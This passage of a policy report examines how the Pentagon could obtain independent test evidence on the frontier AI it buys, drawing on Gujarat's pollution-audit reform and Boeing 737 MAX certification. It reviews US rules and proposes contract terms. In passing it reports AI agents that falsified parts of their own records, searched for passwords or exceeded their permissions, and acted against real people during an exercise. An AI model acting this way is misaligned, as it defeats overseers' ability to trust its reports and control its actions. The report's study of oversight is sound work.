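- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
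- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare false reporting in the two groups.

| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
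| The same, according to the repeat readings | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for soot and dust. According to the repeat readings, 59% of factories exceeded it. The auditors reported figures just below the limit, so the factories appeared to comply without seeming suspiciously clean.

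The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the reform applied, so the auditors themselves did not cause the difference. This suggests that a buyer of AI can get better evidence from existing evaluators by changing how it hires them.

#### Whether the factories polluted less

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Part of this difference came from a few very dirty factories under the old system. When they capped the most extreme readings, the estimated difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had other evidence that those readings were genuine.

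Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened to close a factory or cut its power in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Factories responded to honest audits when they expected the regulator to act on them. A developer would have little reason to fix a fault that the Pentagon had found but was willing to ignore.

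The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment does not show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Higher pay alone would probably have done little, because an auditor could have kept the money and still invented the readings.

Another reason for caution is that about 30% of the factories submitted no audit in a given year, and the dirtiest may have been the most likely not to submit one. The experiment also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the engineers who repeated the readings might have begun to collude with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300.

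### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In aviation, the company being checked supplies the inspectors as well as the money. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, has long delegated much of the technical work to manufacturers' employees. The engineers who design a flight-control system understand it best, and the FAA cannot hire enough people to match them. In March 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate committee that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

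For decades the FAA appointed these employees individually and dealt with them directly. In 2009 it gave Boeing broader authority to choose and manage them through a unit inside the company. An FAA office of fewer than 50 people came to oversee about 1,500 of these employees. They acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they were mounted farther forward, which changed how the plane handled in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing first intended MCAS for unusual high-speed maneuvers, but in 2016 extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail much farther. The software relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings led MCAS to push two airliners' noses down repeatedly, and both crashed,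 killing 346 people.

#### How the checks failed

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognize and counter an unwanted MCAS activation within seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds, a delay that Boeing judged could be catastrophic. House investigators reported in 2020 that several of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known about this result, and found no evidence that any had told the agency.

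The investigators also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the employees in this role who responded, 39% reported undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Factories in Gujarat could find a more lenient auditor, while Boeing could influence its inspectors through their careers without asking for a false result.

Delegation explains only part of the failure. The FAA's own staff decided how much training MAX pilots needed without knowing that MCAS could operate at low speeds. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA staff. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud. Boeing had a strong financial interest in the decision because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training. Government inspectors can make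 the same mistakes as a company's inspectors if the company controls the information they receive.

Delegation had also worked well enough for a long time. The major US airlines had no passenger deaths in accidents from 2010 through 2017, and the FAA had largely certified their aircraft through delegates. Banning delegation would have removed the people under pressure to overlook faults, but also the people most likely to notice them.

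#### What Congress changed in 2020

In October 2018, weeks before the first crash, Congress had passed a law pressing the FAA to make fuller use of delegation. It partly reversed course in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Congress kept delegation, but tried to make it harder for a manufacturer to control its inspectors or hide important information:

- The FAA must approve each employee whom a manufacturer selects to act for it.
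- Those employees may speak directly to the FAA, and managers who interfere with their work expose the company to penalties.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can control the aircraft without a command from the pilots.
- The FAA must review assumptions about how people will react before it delegates certain decisions on critical design features.

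An expert panel created under the act reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganization of its inspection unit had reduced opportunities for retaliation but not eliminated them.

The FAA has since tried something closer to Gujarat's repeat readings. In 2019 it took over the final approval of each new 737 MAX before delivery, and in September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of that work. The company and the agency now issue certificates in alternate weeks. If Boeing's inspectors found far fewer faults in their weeks than the FAA found in its own, the agency would have reason to investigate. This arrangement checks individual planes, so it would not detect a design flaw like MCAS.

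### What would work for AI developers

AI developers, like Boeing, hold most of the knowledge about what they make. The Pentagon would lose a great deal if it disregarded their tests, just as the FAA would if it stopped using Boeing's engineers. The Pentagon could borrow from the 2020 act by asking a developer to name the employees who test its military version and giving them a protected way to report directly to the test office rather than to the CDAO.

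Paying outside evaluators from a central fund would remove one source of pressure on them. But METR refused payment for its work at OpenAI and still depended on the company for access. In Gujarat, a factory could not reject the auditor it was assigned. AI evaluators would need a similar right of entry, and the Pentagon would have to write it into its agreements with developers.

Random assignment would be harder with AI because only a few organizations can test a frontier model in depth, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. The Pentagon could rotate evaluators every two or three years, as long as neither the evaluator nor the developer chose the next assignment.

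#### The missing standard

Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, and the engineers could measure the same chimney with the same method. Frontier models have no agreed limit for most of the risks that matter to the Pentagon. If one evaluator passes a model and another fails it, they may have used different questions or defined failure differently, so the Pentagon could not fairly penalize either for inaccuracy.

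The Pentagon could create a narrower standard for each use by specifying the questions, the model version, the scoring rules and the maximum failure rate. The standard would also have to allow for chance, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a developer reported failures in 3% of 1,000 runs and a repeat produced 4%, chance could easily explain the difference. A rate of 8% in the repeat would be strong evidence that the test or the model had changed, or that the report was wrong.

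Developers could still train their models to pass a fixed standard, and the Boeing case suggests that repeating tests is not enough. The FAA had detailed standards, but anyone repeating Boeing's calculations would have repeated the mistaken assumption about how quickly pilots react. Someone also has to question what the test assumes, for example that an officer will notice a false sentence in an AI summary.

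#### Reputation and repeat business

Developers would reasonably answer that they have reputations to protect. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) describes economists' long-standing view that reputations and brand names can encourage sellers to keep their promises even when no outside authority enforces them. A developer that hopes to sell to the Pentagon for decades has more to lose from a false test report than one making a single sale.

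Reputation works best as a check on sellers when buyers eventually discover the truth. After the MAX crashes, Boeing lost more than $20 billion in compensation, delays and other costs, but the prospect of such losses had not prevented the failure. A model that slightly distorts intelligence summaries may never cause an event as visible as a plane crash, so its developer has less to fear from a weak test.

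Under Gujarat's old system, factories chose their own auditors, so auditors benefited from a reputation for leniency. An AI evaluator that hopes for more work from developers faces a similar temptation to be lenient. If the Pentagon chose the evaluators and compared their results with repeat tests, they would benefit more from a reputation for accuracy.

The Pentagon would not need to repeat every test. If it reran a random 20% of a developer's reported results, as the engineers did in Gujarat, and ten of the results were false, it would have about an 89% chance of catching at least one. That assumes each repeat would expose a false result, which requires the same model version and settings. A developer that had falsified only one result would still have an 80% chance of escaping detection, so the Pentagon should always repeat the few tests on which a decision depends.

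## Laws and proposals that would give the buyer its own evidence

Since December 2025 the US government has adopted several rules on how agencies should judge the AI they buy. The strongest is a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, but the clause mainly covers GSA's own contracts. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to build its own assessment system, and the first required assessments are due by 2028.

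The table compares these rules with two sets of voluntary promises, a state audit law and the British defense ministry's policy.

| Instrument | Who tests | Who pays | What access | Who sees the result | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense act for fiscal 2026, section 1533 | The Pentagon | The Pentagon | No new right to developers' models or records | The Pentagon, which briefs Congress on progress | Nothing specified |
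| White House budget office memo | Mostly the developer | Mostly the developer | System cards and other documents | The buying agency | Possible termination if the vendor refuses to correct a breach |
| GSA clause | The government, if it chooses | Probably shared | Automated tests of the model | The government | Suspension or termination |
| White House accord | The company and an outside auditor | Probably the company | Unclear | Unclear | No legal penalty |
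| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside the company | Unclear | Potentially deep | Unclear | Unclear |
| Illinois audit law, from 2028 | An auditor | Probably the developer | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| UK policy, JSP 936 | The ministry, with suppliers' help | Mostly the ministry | Whatever the contract allows | The ministry | Officials can withhold approval |

### The defense authorization acts

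Congress passes a defense authorization act each year to set Pentagon policy. Section 1533 of the act for fiscal 2026 orders the Secretary to set up a team from across the department to assess AI models. The team must write a standard framework that covers performance, testing, security and documentation of a model's development. It must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use, so a targeting tool could face harder tests than a program that drafts memos. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) gives four deadlines:

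- June 1, 2026, to set up the team
- January 1, 2027, to choose the offices that will lead on AI in each field
- June 1, 2027, to finish the framework
- January 1, 2028, to finish assessing the department's major AI systems

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the first deadline. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) discuss the deadline in *The NDAA* but do not report that the team exists. They also found no public sign, as of June 30, of a separate steering committee on advanced AI that was due by April 1. The Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of completing each step in section 1533, but a step it never completes triggers no briefing.

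The framework's timetable is slow for frontier models. The framework is due in June 2027, the month OpenAI's 2025 agreement is now set to end, so the Pentagon could finish that agreement without a standard way to assess the models it bought. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, gave defense and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so they could adopt the newest models quickly, a deadline about eight months before the framework's.

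Section 1533 has no exemption for classified systems or military operations. But it requires the Pentagon to assess only "major" systems, defined as those that have at least 500 users a year and are connected to an important information system. GenAI.mil easily has enough users, but a targeting tool with 40 trained operators would not, even though its mistakes could kill people. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

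Congress put the CDAO, which signed the 2025 agreements, in charge of the team. The other members come from offices for AI, information technology, research and purchasing. The weapons test office is not a listed member, though the Secretary can add it. The section does not bar the Pentagon from continuing to use a system that does badly. Its most useful provision may be the one that lets the Pentagon rely on other agencies' assessments, such as CAISI's.

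Section 1513 could affect developers more directly. It orders the Pentagon to write security standards against threats such as poisoned training data, and to apply them to AI contractors by changing the DFARS or taking "other similar action". The Pentagon would have to add the standards to other transaction agreements separately. Officials must weigh the security benefits against the harm of slowing AI down. Hegseth wrote in his January strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which suggests he would favor speed.

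Three other parts of the act deal with security, intelligence and autonomous weapons. Under section 1512, the Pentagon had 180 days to write an AI security policy and until August 31, 2026, to report on it, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). Lawfare reported that intelligence agencies must track how well and how safely their AI systems work and write testing standards for common uses. The Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days of waiving its directive on autonomous weapons, which contains the testing rule that OpenAI cites in its agreement.

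A House Armed Services Committee draft of the act for fiscal 2027 lists a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, along with a framework for deploying models rapidly. Basumallik and colleagues describe the reporting as "within DOD", so the program might gather reports from military users without requiring any from developers. The Senate's draft has much more detailed rules on autonomous weapons. Both drafts were still committee versions in July 2026, and the final text could differ substantially.

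### The budget office memo

On December 11, 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memo to carry out President Trump's order against ideological bias in AI. It tells agencies to request four things when they buy a large language model: the acceptable use policy, a system card or similar summary, guides for users, and a way to report bad outputs. An agency could collect all four and learn only what is already on the developer's website.

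An agency may ask for more information if its planned use calls for it. OMB's examples include system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and the methods and results of bias tests. But these requests should concern the memo's two principles, truthfulness and ideological neutrality. An intelligence office could use the memo to ask how often a model invents facts, but would have a weaker basis for asking how often an agent searches for passwords. Agencies can use the disclosures more broadly to compare bids if they say so when inviting bids.

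OMB also advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. This advice does not rule out asking for test records.

The memo binds the military departments, except for their national security systems. By law, these include classified systems and those used for intelligence, weapons or commanding forces, but not routine administrative systems. The memo therefore probably covers a model that drafts personnel letters, but not if it runs on a secret network. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

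### The GSA clause

GSA's clause gives the government a right to test the model. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), let officials run their own benchmarks on the deployed system at any time and keep the questions secret. It required contractors to provide tools to automate the tests. Contractors also had to make a reasonable effort to let the government try a major new version for 30 days, or a minor one for 15, before withdrawing the old one.

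Companies objected to much of the draft. In June 2026 GSA dropped the license for "any lawful Government purpose" and the ban on refusals based on a company's own policies (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). GSA kept the right to run unannounced tests.

GSA also kept that right in the final clause, which it issued on September 28. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors, and may suspend use of a model at any time. The contractor has seven days to report a material change that weakens safeguards or makes outputs less truthful. The clause took effect on October 19, and GSA plans to follow it with a formal rule and another round of public comment.

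Contractors must also provide an audit trail of the steps that an AI agent records, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The audit trail would help investigators after an accident if the agent could not alter it. Some of the OpenAI agents that METR investigated had falsified parts of their records.

The duty to report incidents is narrower. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that it covers only incidents that affect a model used under the contract and could affect government data. The July attack on Hugging Face would probably not have qualified, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model.

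A contractor has to pass the clause on only to subcontractors that handle government data. If a cloud company sells the government a model that runs on the company's own machines, and the developer never sees the prompts, the developer could fall outside the clause even though it knows the most about the model. The cloud company would still have to tell the government about changes, but Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that the company may depend on the developer for that information.

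Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." This makes sense for privacy, since a company that never receives the data cannot leak it, but it works badly for safety evidence because the developer holds most of it.

*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the clause covers chatbots, agents and document tools bought through GSA. The Pentagon can buy through GSA, so the clause may apply to some military purchases. It does not automatically apply to agreements that the CDAO signs itself, including its 2025 agreements. The CDAO could still copy the testing right into its own agreements and point out that GSA already requires it.

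### Voluntary promises and state audits

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, September 2026). It is voluntary and not legally enforceable.

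All four developers from the 2025 agreements signed the accord, so the audits could cover the companies the Pentagon buys from. But if each company hires its own auditor, the auditor will have the same reason to be lenient as the auditors hired by factories in Gujarat. The accord alone does not entitle the Pentagon to an auditor's findings about a military version, but the Pentagon could require the auditor's full report as a condition of its next agreement with each company.

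Earlier that month, Amodei had called for third-party evaluators inside AI companies in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to accepting them. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, September 2026) reports that Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who spends months inside a company could notice an alert that a visitor might never hear about, like the one OpenAI's staff dismissed in June. The benefit to the Pentagon depends on whether the evaluator may report to it without the company's approval. METR did not have that freedom when it published its findings on OpenAI.

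Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028. A state has no authority over how the Pentagon tests classified systems, so the law will not give the military evidence about its own versions of the models. It could help indirectly, because a custom government model usually starts out as a commercial one. But if the auditors mainly check whether a developer followed its own safety plan, the Pentagon will learn little about whether the plan suits military use.

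### The British defense ministry's approach

*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2024), known as JSP 936, requires the ministry's own project teams to assess risks and collect evidence throughout an AI system's life. Senior officers are responsible for AI in their parts of the organization. The policy is mandatory within the ministry and covers military uses of AI as well as office work.

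The British policy makes it clearer who has to act when evidence is missing. An official who approves a model based on a system card has to defend that decision under the policy. A comparable US rule would require a named officer to accept the risk in writing before each military use.

But JSP 936 binds officials, not suppliers. A British team that uses a frontier model through an API still has to negotiate for the developer's test records. If the developer refuses, the team can only test the product from outside, limit its use or buy a different one.

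### Five terms that leave the weights with the developer

The Pentagon could ask for five terms in its next agreements, none of which would require it to take a copy of a model. The table gives rough costs for a developer that releases six versions a year, assuming an engineer costs $10,000 a week.

| Term | What the developer would provide | Yearly cost | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test reports | Two engineers for three weeks per version | $360,000 | Attackers or rivals could use them |
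| A right to retest each version | 5,000 runs per version, at $10 each | $300,000 | Testing would delay improvements |
| Filters-off access for cleared testers | Two engineers all year to run and watch a separate system | $1,040,000 | The model could do harm during a test |
| Notice of incidents within 72 hours | One engineer for half the year | $260,000 | Early reports may be wrong, and may leak |
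| Assigned auditors | One engineer for 13 weeks to help them | $130,000 | Auditors could reveal secrets or misread results |

The total is about $2.1 million a year, which is about 1% of the $200 million ceiling on each 2025 agreement but slightly more than the Pentagon first committed to OpenAI. A developer would reasonably expect separate payment. The actual cost could be several times higher, especially on a classified network, and the Pentagon would also have to pay its testers and auditors.

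Full test reports should include failed runs, the exact version and settings, and the number of attempts. The developer could let cleared officials read the most sensitive parts but not keep a copy. The agreement should specify a minimum set of tests so the developer cannot avoid bad results by testing less.

To retest each new version, the Pentagon could revive the trial period from GSA's first draft. The developer would keep the old version running while officials tested the new one, except when it had to make an urgent security repair.

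Developers have the strongest grounds for resisting access to models with their filters off, because some agents in one of AISI's exercises acted against real people and organizations. But instead of asking every developer to build a second system, the Pentagon could send staff with security clearances to join CAISI's tests of models with their filters off. The agreement would have to specify who contains the model and who pays for any damage.

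The duty to report incidents should start early enough to have covered the June alert at OpenAI, but the first notice could be a few lines that the developer could correct later. After California's lawsuit against OpenAI, developers would want the Pentagon to keep early reports confidential. They might also want it to promise not to end the agreement solely because they gave prompt notice of an incident.

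The Pentagon should choose and pay the auditors, though a developer could object to one with a conflict of interest.

If the Pentagon could get only two of these terms, it should choose the test reports and the right to retest. Officials could then compare a developer's results with their own, at a cost of about $660,000 a year in this example. The GSA clause is also a precedent for retesting.

### The case against more conditions

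Testing can delay troops' access to useful models. If a developer releases four major versions a year and the Pentagon spends 30 days testing each, military users will be a version behind for 120 days, or about a third of the year. This matters little for drafting memos, but when the military is defending a network against an enemy who has the newest model, the delay could do more harm than the faults that testers find. The Pentagon could allow new versions for low-risk work immediately and delay them only for uses where a failure would be serious.

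Some suppliers may also leave the federal market or never bid. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, told GSA that the agency's June draft would impose unworkable duties on developers of open-weight models. A company that publishes its weights may have no contract with the firm that sells a product built on them, and may not know about the sale. PSC also asked GSA to phase in the requirements and reduce the compliance burden.

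Fixed costs would be hardest for smaller companies to bear. The $2.1 million in the example is 42% of a $5 million agreement. If the Pentagon imposed the same terms on everyone, it could become even more dependent on the few largest developers. It could reduce that risk by paying the costs itself or by reserving the more expensive terms for models in sensitive use.

A contract term can be workable even when industry resists it. The Coalition for Government Procurement, which submitted *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), represents companies that make a significant share of sales under GSA contracts, so GSA had good reason to listen to them. GSA gave up several of its most disputed terms but kept the government's right to test. The clause has been in force only since October 2026, so it is too early to tell whether suppliers will leave because of it.

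The objection that the Pentagon would get paperwork without learning from it is harder to answer. In *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) question whether the Pentagon has the data it needs to assess proprietary AI systems and criticize its cuts to testing. More data would not make up for those cuts. An office with nobody to read a 200-page test report may even become less careful because it has the report on file.

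The Pentagon could limit this risk by requesting a document only when a named official can say which decision about the military's use of the model it might change. For example, a report on how often an agent exceeds its permissions could lead an administrator to take away its password.
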